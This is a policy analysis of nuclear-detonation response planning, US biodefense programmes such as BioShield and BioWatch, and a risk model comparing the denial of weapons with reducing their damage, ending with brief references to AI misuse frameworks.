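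These calculations assume that everybody follows the plan. At Three Mile Island in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the damaged reactor to leave. His advice covered a few thousand people, but more than 100,000 left. After a nuclear explosion, many parents would want to fetch their children from school. Federal planners have a sample message telling parents that schools are in lockdown and will not release children until emergency responders say it is safe, but some parents would go anyway.

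### Hospitals, fires and rescuers

Shelter could save far more people from radiation than medical care could. In federal estimates that Livermore reproduces, a dose of 600 rem kills 95 to 100 percent of people without treatment and about half of those who get it. Fallout that would deliver 600 rem outdoors would deliver 60 rem in a basement with a protection factor of 10, and that dose is very unlikely to kill anyone. At 300 rem, treatment reduces the death rate from 30–50 percent to 15–30 percent. Treatment includes drugs such as filgrastim, which helps the bone marrow make white blood cells. American regulators approved it for radiation sickness in 2015. Patients may need repeated injections, blood tests and weeks of protection from infection.

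Burns and blast injuries would overwhelm hospitals. The United States has roughly 2,000 burn-center beds. Other cities would be intact and could take patients, but rescuers would first have to get the injured past blocked roads, and FEMA tells planners to expect no significant federal help at the scene for 24 to 72 hours. Many patients would have radiation sickness as well as burns or wounds, a combination deadlier than either alone.

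FEMA tells rescuers to take shelter when the radiation outside exceeds 10 rem an hour, except in an emergency such as a fire. The guideline for lifesaving work is a total of 25 rem, and only volunteers who understand the risk should exceed it. In the Washington neighborhood, a firefighter would reach 25 rem in five minutes if he went out an hour after the explosion, and in about three and a half hours if he went out a day after it. Protective suits don't stop gamma rays, and a bulky one may increase the dose by slowing the wearer down.

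Rescuers upwind can start much sooner if they know they are upwind. Livermore suggests that fire stations report which of three ranges their radiation readings fall in, which would give commanders a rough map of the fallout and let crews outside it go to work. Many of the small detectors that police carry are designed to find smuggled material and cannot measure radiation this strong, but the Washington area has bought a model that can.

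If fires spread through the moderate zone, people would have to leave their shelters during the hours when fallout was most dangerous. Livermore expects several hundred fires within a few kilometers of the explosion, with little water pressure to fight them. FEMA thinks modern American construction makes a firestorm unlikely, but concedes that no one understands such fires well.

The warning has to reach people within minutes. The explosion may knock out power and phones for miles, but battery radios could still pick up stations outside the damaged area, and most car radios should work. FEMA (2013) prepared messages in advance and tested them for comprehension with focus groups. Such messages had been translated into 29 languages by the time of a later briefing from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Someone must still decide to send the warning. In the fictional attack that opens FEMA's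 manual, the city's leaders are at a downtown event and do not answer their phones, so two emergency staff members approve it.

### Long Beach and the second bomb

Even a perfect response to the fallout would not prevent most of the economic damage. In a 2006 RAND study, *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack*, Charles Meade and Roger Molander imagined a ten-kiloton bomb exploding in a shipping container at the port of Long Beach, California. They estimated that about 60,000 people might die from the blast or radiation. Six million might try to leave the Los Angeles area, and two to three million might need new homes because of contamination. The early costs could exceed $1 trillion, at least ten times their figure for the September 11 attacks.

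Meade and Molander were less certain about the longer-term losses, which would depend on what governments and businesses did next. The explosion could destroy the neighboring ports of Long Beach and Los Angeles, along with refineries that supplied about a third of the gasoline west of the Rockies. Officials might then close every other American port for fear that another container held a bomb. That would interrupt trade throughout the country, while shipping companies, insurers and lenders would press for a return to normal business. A better plan for deciding when to reopen the ports might therefore save more money than anything rescuers could do in Long Beach.

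A second bomb was a central concern of "The Day After", a 2007 article in *The Washington Quarterly* by Ashton Carter, Michael May and William Perry. Perry had been secretary of defense, Carter would later hold the same post, and May had directed the Livermore laboratory. They pointed out that a group with one bomb might have more, and would probably claim to have more even if it did not. People in other cities would want to leave, or at least to send their children away. The government could not easily reassure them, because nobody could quickly prove that there was no second bomb. Inspections of large plants show that a country may not even be sure that none of its own plutonium is missing.

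People in those other cities would need different advice, because staying indoors protects against fallout that is already on its way, but people who fear an explosion tomorrow are safer somewhere else. If several large cities emptied at once, the country would face the problems of crisis relocation and a shortage of the drivers, doctors and hotel rooms that the bombed city needed. A president who told people to stay would be taking responsibility for their lives on very little information. To find out how much material was missing, the United States would also need help from the country it came from, which is an argument against immediate retaliation.

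Carter, May and Perry wanted the federal government to plan on taking charge because they expected a nuclear explosion to overwhelm any city and state. FEMA's manual treats the emergency response as mainly a local job. These positions can be reconciled because they concern different decisions. In a 2018 talk that FEMA published, Brooke Buddemeier, a health physicist who worked on the Livermore study, argued for local authority because the decisions that save the most lives come in the first minutes and hours, too soon for Washington to make them. But only the federal government could decide what to do about the ports, a second bomb or a foreign supplier.

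### How ready American cities are

In 2013 the GAO reported on a survey of emergency managers in major American cities. Fewer than half of the 27 who answered had a specific plan for a nuclear explosion. Many considered an attack less of a risk than other hazards, which is reasonable in cities that flood often. At the federal level, Craig DeAtley found in *The “Day After Disaster” – Revisited* that the Department of Homeland Security had published a strategy for a terrorist nuclear explosion in 2010 but had not yet put it into effect across the department.

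The written advice has improved since then. The third edition of FEMA's manual came out in 2022, and a companion guide followed in 2023. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Planning for the First 72 Hours After a Nuclear Detonation* summarizes the guide, which breaks the response into five missions and ten tactics, starting with an immediate alert to get inside. But according to the National Academies' *Response to and Recovery from Nuclear Incidents* (2024), preparedness depends almost entirely on local, state and regional authorities, although only the federal government can provide key information and rare expertise. Exercises rarely include recovery or the disruptions that would follow a real emergency, so a city can do well in a drill without having practiced for blocked roads, failing hospitals or people who refuse to stay indoors.

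In March 2025 President Trump ordered that state and local governments take a larger role in preparedness. They were already responsible for the first hour of the response, so the order changes little there. It could matter more for resources that cities can't easily supply themselves, such as fallout models, specialized medical teams and aircraft that measure radiation. Local officials also have little reason to spend their own money preparing for an attack that may never happen and would probably strike another city if it did.

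In July 2022, New York City's emergency management department released a 90-second video on what to do after a nuclear detonation. The presenter announces that "the big one has hit" and tells viewers to get inside, stay inside and stay tuned. She ends with "You got this." Many New Yorkers were puzzled or alarmed because there was no specific threat, and others made fun of the video. Mayor Eric Adams defended the video, which came soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, by saying it was better to be safe than sorry.

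The advice in the video was sound, and the mockery is poor evidence that people would ignore the advice in an emergency. British readers had also mocked *Protect and Survive*. The video's cheerful ending was probably a mistake, since it encouraged viewers to judge the advice against the destruction of the whole city. A short explanation of how quickly fallout decays would have given them a reason to follow the advice.

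### Is such planning false comfort?

Planning for one small bomb is much less open to the charge of deception that cities made against crisis relocation. It doesn't require anyone to evacuate a hundred cities in advance or dig trenches. Most people in danger from fallout are within a few minutes of a building that would protect them, and the rest of the country can still send food, doctors and buses.

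The charge has some merit as a criticism of how officials might present the numbers. The 98 percent figure from the Washington model, like the old claim of 80 percent survival in a nuclear war, depends on people following the plan, and it excludes people killed by the blast. Honest officials would tell the public that tens of thousands might die whatever the city did, and that many others could survive by staying indoors for a day.

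Some people also worry that planning for the aftermath might make officials less careful about prevention. That would be a bad trade, since no response could undo the deaths from the blast or the trillion dollars in losses at Long Beach. But prepared warnings, radiation meters and a few exercises cost so little that they need not take money from guarding uranium and plutonium.

The case for planning gets weaker as the number of bombs rises. The third edition of the manual covers attacks by other countries as well as terrorists, including air bursts and yields up to 100 kilotons. Getting inside is still good advice in such an attack, although fire is a greater danger than fallout after an air burst. The rest of the plan relies on neighboring cities for hospitals, fire crews and shelter for evacuees, and in a larger war those cities might need the same help.

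## Why did biodefense after 2001 turn to countermeasures while nuclear policy kept to material control?

In September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American news organizations and later to two senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. President Bush's administration now had to prepare for biological as well as nuclear terrorism. It mostly paid to guard, remove and detect uranium and plutonium against the nuclear threat, while its biodefense money went mostly to medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and diagnostics held or developed against a biological, chemical or radiological threat.

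### BioShield, BioWatch and the stockpile

The anthrax letters suggested that treatment could work. Common antibiotics killed the strain in the letters, and thousands of people who might have inhaled spores took them as a precaution. Without such drugs, more people would have died, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). But few of the other threats that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) considered most dangerous had an effective vaccine or treatment. The diseases were so rare that no company could expect to recover the cost of developing vaccines or treatments for them.

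Congress tried to create a market for countermeasures with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which provided $5.6 billion over ten years. The Department of Health and Human Services could promise to buy products that still needed up to ten years of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Purchases would go to the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of drugs, vaccines and supplies that the government had started in 1999 and could ship to any state. The law also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize unapproved products in an emergency.

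Two other programs began in 2003. BioWatch put air samplers in about 30 large cities, and technicians took the filters to a laboratory each day to test for dangerous microbes. The administration also offered smallpox vaccine to health workers, in case terrorists or Iraq had obtained the virus. In April 2004 a presidential directive, "Biodefense for the 21st Century", divided the government's work into threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. Keeping dangerous microbes from terrorists was only one part of prevention and protection.

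### How the spending compares

The health department had $6.7 billion for countermeasures and related work in fiscal 2025, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from its Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. The Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation programs received about $2.4 billion that year. The federal offices that regulate access to dangerous pathogens are much smaller and probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

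These totals exaggerate the contrast. The $6.7 billion includes about $2.9 billion for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), much of it for research also useful against natural diseases. Laboratories pay for most of their own locks, guards and record-keeping. Even so, no reasonable adjustment would make access control the larger part of biodefense.

### Why pathogens are harder to control than plutonium

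Chyba and Greninger (2004) argued in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* that success against nuclear proliferation is a poor guide to biology. Terrorists cannot make their own fissile material, but biotechnology was spreading quickly because countries wanted its medical and agricultural benefits. Chyba and Greninger concluded that civilization would have to "cope with, rather than shape, its biological future".

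The political scientist Gregory Koblentz reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004). He points out that, apart from smallpox, the pathogens that most worry governments live in nature and are held in many germ banks around the world. The equipment also has ordinary uses, so an inspector would see much the same things in a weapons program as in a vaccine factory. The kind of accounting the IAEA does for plutonium would not help much either. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, but microbes multiply, so a missing sample could matter even if it was too small for an inventory to reveal.

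Chyba adds in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* that biological weapons programs face no industrial bottleneck as severe as uranium enrichment. Strict controls would also do more harm in biology. About 14 million people a year were dying of infectious diseases when Chyba wrote, and he warned that poor countries would object to rules that slowed medical research to prevent hypothetical attacks.

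Biology also gives the defender some advantages. Vaccines can protect people before an attack, and most infections take several days to cause symptoms, which leaves time to detect the attack and hand out drugs. Koblentz therefore considers biological weapons in some ways more vulnerable to countermeasures than nuclear ones. No drug can protect people from a nuclear blast. Better disease surveillance and new drugs also help in natural outbreaks, so the spending benefits the public even if no attack comes. *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (Koblentz, 2010) later proposed a single definition of biosecurity that covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks.

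The cost to the defender is a serious objection to relying on countermeasures. American intelligence estimated that Iraq's biological weapons program cost $100 million to $200 million. Koblentz compares this with the more than $250 million that the Pentagon spent over six years to vaccinate its troops against anthrax alone. At that point, only 83,000 of 2.4 million had completed the series. A new biodefense vaccine took eight to ten years and $300 million to $400 million to develop. The open literature discussed about 30 pathogens suitable for a mass-casualty weapon, and an attacker would need only one pathogen for which the defender had no vaccine. Developing a vaccine for all 30 would have cost $9 billion to $12 billion before the government bought any doses.

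A vaccine that works may later fail because an opponent finds a way around it. Chyba and Greninger warn against assuming that this won't happen, which they call the "fallacy of the last move". In 2001, as the United States was preparing to buy smallpox vaccine for everyone, Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a related mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice.

This resembles the problem of missile defense, but few terrorists can respond to new defenses as the Soviet Union could. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but when it tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993, it used a generally harmless vaccine strain. Chyba and Greninger hoped that researchers could find defenses too difficult for such groups to get around. They also wanted to keep export controls and protect stocks of the worst pathogens, because these measures could be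 worth taking even if they did not solve the whole problem.

### Biology, the anthrax letters and existing agencies

The anthrax letters and the agencies already at work might explain the difference between biodefense and nuclear policy just as well as biology does. The government chose countermeasures before the letters were sent, starting the stockpile in 1999 and ordering new smallpox vaccine in 2000. But the letters help explain why civilian biodefense spending rose from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to around $4 billion the following year.

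The letters probably also influenced which drugs and vaccines the government bought. From fiscal 2015 to 2021, it spent nearly $5 billion of its regular appropriations on stockpile purchases, mostly for anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday's *GAO*. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the health agencies now rank new respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities.

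The experience of existing agencies also had some effect. NIH knew how to fund medical research, and its annual biodefense budget grew by $1.5 billion. The Energy Department had nuclear laboratories and had spent ten years securing uranium in the former Soviet Union. But habit was not the main explanation, because an agency used to locking up uranium would then have treated pathogens the same way.

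The Nunn-Lugar program for securing the Soviet arsenal had the chance to apply material control to pathogens. It dismantled a large anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and improved security at laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, but it also built laboratories and trained staff to detect natural outbreaks. Its partners could not give up their samples as they had given up uranium, because their doctors and veterinarians needed to recognize the diseases those pathogens cause.

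Smallpox is a useful test because it no longer exists in nature. Official stocks remain at only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, and governments guard them much as they guard plutonium. The United States also bought enough vaccine for its whole population, partly because the Soviet Union had reportedly made smallpox into a weapon and nobody could be sure that every sample was accounted for. So governments did control the material when only a few places held a pathogen. The differences between germs and fissile material best explain why the government relied on countermeasures, while the 2001 letters explain much of the spending and its focus on anthrax.

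### Controls on laboratories and synthetic DNA

The United States also kept trying to deny would-be attackers access to dangerous pathogens. In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and the next year Congress passed a law to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that hold these agents must register with CDC or the Agriculture Department, keep inventories and accept inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Since 2012 stricter rules, including checks on staff reliability, have applied to the select agents that officials consider most dangerous.

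The select agent rules offer limited protection against an insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job required access to anthrax. Biodefense research has since given thousands of people approved access to select agents. Nuclear security has less of a problem with insiders gaining access through defensive work, because treating radiation sickness does not require anyone to handle weapons material.

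Locked laboratories also matter less if someone can make a virus without a natural sample. Researchers in New York announced in 2002 that they had done this with polio. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers have voluntarily screened orders this way since 2009, but a buyer can look for one that does not.

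In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, starting in 2025. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules. The deadline passed without a new version, although the administration's July 2025 AI plan again called for such a requirement. At the start of 2026, American screening still depended mainly on individual companies' policies. Members of both parties have introduced bills to make screening compulsory.

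European Union law controls exports of listed pathogens and some of their genetic material, while national laws govern who may possess them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the act before it becomes law. Compulsory screening would be the nearest biological equivalent to the nuclear exporters' guidelines, but it would not keep people from obtaining pathogens found in nature.

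### The smallpox vaccination campaign

In December 2002 the Bush administration planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers who would respond to a smallpox attack, and then to offer the vaccine to as many as ten million other health and emergency workers. By the end of 2003 the CDC had counted 39,213 civilian vaccinations, about 8 percent of the initial 500,000 target. The armed services had vaccinated about 450,000 people by mid-2003, but they could order most of those people to take part.

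Nurses and doctors had good reasons to hesitate. The smallpox vaccine had killed one or two of every million first-time recipients. At that rate, 500,000 vaccinations would cause at most about one death, but some recipients in 2003 also developed inflammation of the heart. The benefit was much harder to estimate, because nobody had caught smallpox since 1978 and the public could not check the intelligence about Iraq. Congress did not pass a compensation plan for injured volunteers until April 2003, three months after vaccinations began. Interest fell further after invading forces found no smallpox in Iraq.

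The smallpox vaccine stockpile was more successful than the vaccination campaign. By the early 2010s the government had enough doses for the whole population, according to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops countermeasures for the health department. Vaccination soon after exposure can still prevent smallpox or make it less severe, so most people can safely wait for evidence of an attack before being vaccinated. The stockpile burdened people only as taxpayers, while the vaccination campaign, like the shelter program, had asked them to accept a personal burden in peacetime against a danger they could not see.

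### What BioWatch can detect

BioWatch can take up to 36 hours to detect a pathogen. That might still leave time for treatment, but the government does not know how well the system works. Homeland Security officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that they had never specified how sensitive the equipment must be to do this. They cannot test the system by releasing live pathogens in a city, and laboratory tests with substitutes leave a great deal of uncertainty. The department canceled a faster replacement in 2014.

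False alarms made the warnings harder to use. GAO counted 149 between 2003 and 2014, or about one a month (WRVO, 2015). After an alarm in Washington in 2005, officials considered closing the National Mall. They disregarded the alarm, as officials elsewhere did with other alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Most false alarms apparently came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia. At the same rate, if a real attack occurred once in 20 years, there would be about 250 false alarms for every real one, so a sensible official would want more evidence before acting.

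The Homeland Security inspector general's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) found further problems. BioWatch covered parts of only 22 states and could detect just six of the 14 agents in the department's 2017 threat assessment. The program had also stopped running regular full-scale exercises with local officials. Auditors counted 906 occasions in about 21 months when a sampler lost power, sometimes because someone had unplugged it. Few samples were lost as a result. The share would have been about 4 percent if each of the 35 areas had only one sampler, and the areas had more.

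BioWatch cost an average of $76 million a year from 2018 to 2020, much less than the health department's countermeasure budget. A faster replacement would face some of the same difficulties. GAO's 2021 review, *Biodefense*, notes that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can set off the kind of sensor Homeland Security was considering.

### What BioShield bought

In BioShield's first contract, signed in November 2004, the government agreed to pay VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. It canceled the contract in December 2006 because VaxGen had missed a deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. The contract was worth more than a third of everything BioShield had awarded. BioShield guaranteed a buyer, but a small company still had to pay for years of development before it had anything to sell. Congress created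 BARDA in December 2006 to help fund that development.

Later results were better. ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) reports that the program had spent over $12 billion and supported 39 products. Three of these, all for radiation or nuclear emergencies, already had FDA approval. Twenty-two of the other 36 had gained approval, two were available under different rules, and six were in late development. ASPR does not say what happened to the remaining six. Getting 22 approvals out of 36 is good for drug development, though BioShield generally chose products that others had already brought through the early stages.

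FDA approval does not always show that a drug works in people. Researchers cannot infect volunteers with smallpox or anthrax, so the FDA can rely on animal studies instead. ASPR credits two smallpox antivirals with helping to curb the mpox outbreak that began in 2022. But in two later NIH trials, one of them, tecovirimat, did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo, though it might still work against smallpox. The best evidence of BioShield's value comes from other products, including an Ebola vaccine that health workers used in several African outbreaks and a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox.

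BioShield has also avoided the yearly struggle for money that weakened civil defense. Its first $5.6 billion was available for ten years, which protected it from annual votes as a building code protected Swiss shelters. It has since relied on annual appropriations, but these have been steady in recent years, at $780 million in fiscal 2022 and $825 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025). The alliance represents companies that develop countermeasures, and shelters had no comparable industry to lobby for them.

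### What the COVID-19 response owed to earlier spending

Earlier research helped produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. NIH scientists had studied how to make a vaccine against a related coronavirus, and since 2013 the Pentagon's research agency had funded Moderna's work on messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. In December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, the FDA used its emergency power from the BioShield Act to authorize the first vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the vaccine used a protein design NIH scientists had helped invent, and the government had ordered 100 million doses in advance.

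The stockpile was much less useful. It had given out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million, and officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year. The government had paid to keep a Baltimore factory ready for a pandemic, but the factory contaminated vaccine ingredients, and manufacturers had to discard the equivalent of nearly 400 million doses.

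In 2004, Chyba and Greninger warned that another disease might spread too easily to be contained by quarantine, which had stopped severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003. COVID-19 later killed more than a million Americans. The pandemic strengthened the case for research that applies to many diseases, but it gave little support to stockpiling drugs against a short list of expected threats.

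### Cuts and new plans in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the health department ended 22 BARDA projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed. The decision moved BARDA away from the technology that had produced vaccines fastest in 2020.

The president's request for fiscal 2026 kept total spending on countermeasures at about $6.7 billion but moved money from late development and purchasing to research.

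| Agency or program | Fiscal 2025 | Request for fiscal 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | $2,852 million | $3,497 million | +23% |
| BARDA, including BioShield | $2,148 million | $1,783 million | −17% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $750 million | −23% |
| CDC programs | $440 million | $410 million | −7% |
| FDA | $261 million | $234 million | −10% |

ASPR estimates that the agencies need $66.9 billion over the five years to fiscal 2029, and that they would fall $33.5 billion short if funding stayed at the 2026 request level. The agencies made these estimates without weighing other uses for the money. BARDA alone puts its fiscal 2027 needs at $13.7 billion, nearly eight times the 2026 request, so the total is closer to a list of what the agencies want than to a budget.

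The stockpile's more immediate problem is paying to replace products as they expire. BioShield pays for a product at first, but replacements must come out of the stockpile's own budget. Up to 13 products are due to move to that budget by fiscal 2029. If the stockpile cannot afford them, companies with no other customers may stop making them, and the government would lose much of what it spent on development. The food and medicine in Kennedy's shelters also expired, whereas the uranium that Russia diluted in the 1990s does not need to be replaced.

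In September 2026 the Pentagon and NIH agreed to develop countermeasures together, according to *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, 2026). Homeland Security still ran BioWatch in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. It plans "large investments" in detecting biological threats, including new test sites, according to *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). In 2015 GAO had recommended that the department first decide what size of attack its sensors must detect and measure whether the existing ones could do it, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

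## When is it better to deny a weapon than to reduce its damage?

When the United States guarded uranium and when it stockpiled drugs against anthrax, it was trying to reduce the harm it could expect from future attacks. That harm is the product of five terms:

expected harm = willing attackers × share who get access × chance of success × damage × share of damage not averted

Suppose 20 groups want to attack this year, a tenth of them can get the weapon, and a tenth of those succeed. A successful attack would kill 10,000 people if there were no response, but the response saves half of them. The expected toll is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.5, or 1,000 deaths. Denial lowers the share of groups that can get the weapon, and shelters and drugs lower the share of those 10,000 people who die. Because the terms multiply, halving either share would save an expected 500 lives.

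In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to catastrophes that might kill everyone. They multiply the chances that a catastrophe begins, that it becomes global, and that it then leaves no survivors, and ask which of the three a government could halve the most times. A probability close to 100 percent is often a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the earth, for example, little could keep the damage from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

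The cheapest improvements usually come first, so a government with a large budget should eventually divide it among several ways of reducing risk. Halving the remaining harm can be very expensive. By the Pentagon's 1964 estimates, roughly halving American deaths in a 400-missile attack would have cost $36 billion, and the Soviet Union could have reversed much of the gain by building more missiles.

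### How long a halving lasts

A cheap measure may still be a poor choice if it soon stops working. In an example with invented numbers, attacks do one unit of harm a year without countermeasures. Denial immediately leaves only 10 percent of willing attackers with access to the weapon, but that share then doubles every year until all of them have it. Hardening, which here means any measure that reduces the damage from attacks, has no effect in year 0 and then removes a fifth of the remaining damage each year.

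| Year | Neither | Denial alone | Hardening alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Total | 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Denial is better each year before year 3, and hardening is better each year from then on. Denial's early lead keeps its running total lower until year 6, when the totals are 4.5 for denial and 4.0 for hardening. A government planning five years ahead would therefore choose denial, and one planning ten years ahead would choose hardening.

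The ranking also depends on how strong the controls are and how fast they leak. If denial had cut access only to 50 percent, its five-year total would be 4.5, and hardening would have the lower running total from year 2 on. If access had stayed at 10 percent, hardening would need about 50 years to catch up, even if it could keep removing a fifth of the damage every year.

Denial and hardening work well together because denial is strongest while hardening has barely begun. But each adds less once the other is in place. Hardening saves 1.6 units by itself and 1.2 on top of denial, so a government that already has good controls should be willing to spend somewhat less on it. Denial by itself only postpones the harm in this example, since by year 4 the attacks are as damaging as they would have been with no action.

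### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) multiplies probabilities in a similar way to estimate the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack. He assumes two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance per year of seriously attempting to get a weapon or fissile material. Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. A group that succeeds has a 40 percent chance of turning what it got into a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering it. Together, these give a 3.4 percent chance of an attack each year, or 29 percent over ten years. He puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion. Bunn presents these numbers as plausible values for an example.

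Bunn then supposes that better security halves the chance that a theft succeeds, makes black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to work, and deters a fifth of the attempts. With these changes, the ten-year risk falls to 14 percent. Governments would have to prevent about half of the $4 trillion loss to achieve as much by responding better. That looks much harder, because the figure includes worldwide economic and political effects that no fallout shelter would prevent. Bunn puts prevention first because governments know where their material is until someone steals it, after which it could be anywhere. He also supports some preparation, such as extra capacity to treat burns and radiation sickness.

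Bunn calculates that a counterterrorism campaign that eliminated a fifth of the groups and made the others 40 percent less likely to succeed would reduce the ten-year risk to 9.4 percent. But the terms multiply, and 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48, so the risk should fall by about half, to 15 percent. He seems to have applied the 40 percent cut to the yearly risk of an attack instead of the chance that one attempt succeeds.

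*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* finds that estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. The comparison between denying a weapon and reducing its damage is less uncertain than the total risk, because the benefits of both scale with the unknown number of willing attackers. But that number matters a great deal to whether either is worth the money.

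### Where the formula fails

The Department of Homeland Security has calculated risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) warned that methods based on this formula could misdirect spending. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) approved of the department's models for floods and earthquakes but found the formula inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Unlike natural hazards, terrorists can respond to defenses by choosing weaker targets.

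American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993) found that the detectors also led to more kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. Denial can still help when attackers switch, because the replacement may do less harm. A group that cannot get a nuclear bomb may use ordinary explosives, which kill far fewer people. Switching is a bigger problem when the alternative is just as bad, such as stealing uranium from a poorly guarded site after another site has improved its security.

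*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which guarding only the most likely target is a mistake. An attack on one port has a 60 percent chance of success, and an attack on another has a 30 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one port, reducing the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both, reducing the deaths to 200,000 at whichever is attacked. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the first port would work, and will try the second if it would not, protecting only the first port saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000.

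The terms may also be linked through the attackers' skill. If 100 willing attackers include ten experts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and 90 amateurs, each with a 1 percent chance, the expected total is 5.9 successes. A control that stops every amateur and no expert cuts access by 90 percent but prevents only 0.9 of those 5.9 successes, or 15 percent of the harm. Multiplying the averages would overstate the control's benefit.

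Defenses may also share a weakness. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) stresses that layers of defense must be independent, as in nuclear reactor design. If two layers each stop 90 percent of attacks independently, 1 percent of attacks get through both. But if a power failure or a corrupt employee disables both layers in one attack out of 20, about 6 percent get through. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping plans for a power outage on computers, and acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between layers.

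A 1 percent chance of ten million deaths has the same expected harm as the certainty of 100,000. A government may reasonably fear the first more, because the country might not recover from it. If even half the damage would be ruinous, halving the probability of an attack is better than halving the damage. If the country could recover from half the damage, halving the damage may be worth more. Nixon and Kahn disagreed about shelters partly because Nixon thought 40 million deaths would destroy the United States and Kahn did not.

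The damage from a contagious disease depends on how soon its spread is stopped. If cases double every five days, stopping the growth ten days earlier leaves a quarter as many. Reducing the number of attackers may also help less than the formula suggests, because one release can start an epidemic and a second may add little. If ten groups each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent, and with five groups it is still 83 percent. Halving the number of groups with access therefore reduces the risk of an epidemic by only about a seventh, although it would nearly halve the risk if each group's chance were 1 percent.

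### When to restrict capabilities

The formula also leaves out the burden a restriction places on people who mean no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes this burden central to its framework, which divides misuse into the stages of a "Misuse Chain". An attacker needs certain capabilities, uses them to cause harm, and then faces a response. A government can restrict the capabilities, reduce the harm, or punish the attacker and change the rules afterwards. The response can also prevent future harm. American law, for instance, caps a cardholder's liability for credit card fraud at $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

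Anderljung and Hazell think it is often better to act at the later stages of misuse, because by then it is clearer what someone has done. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. Nearly every restriction that stops bad uses also stops some good ones, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

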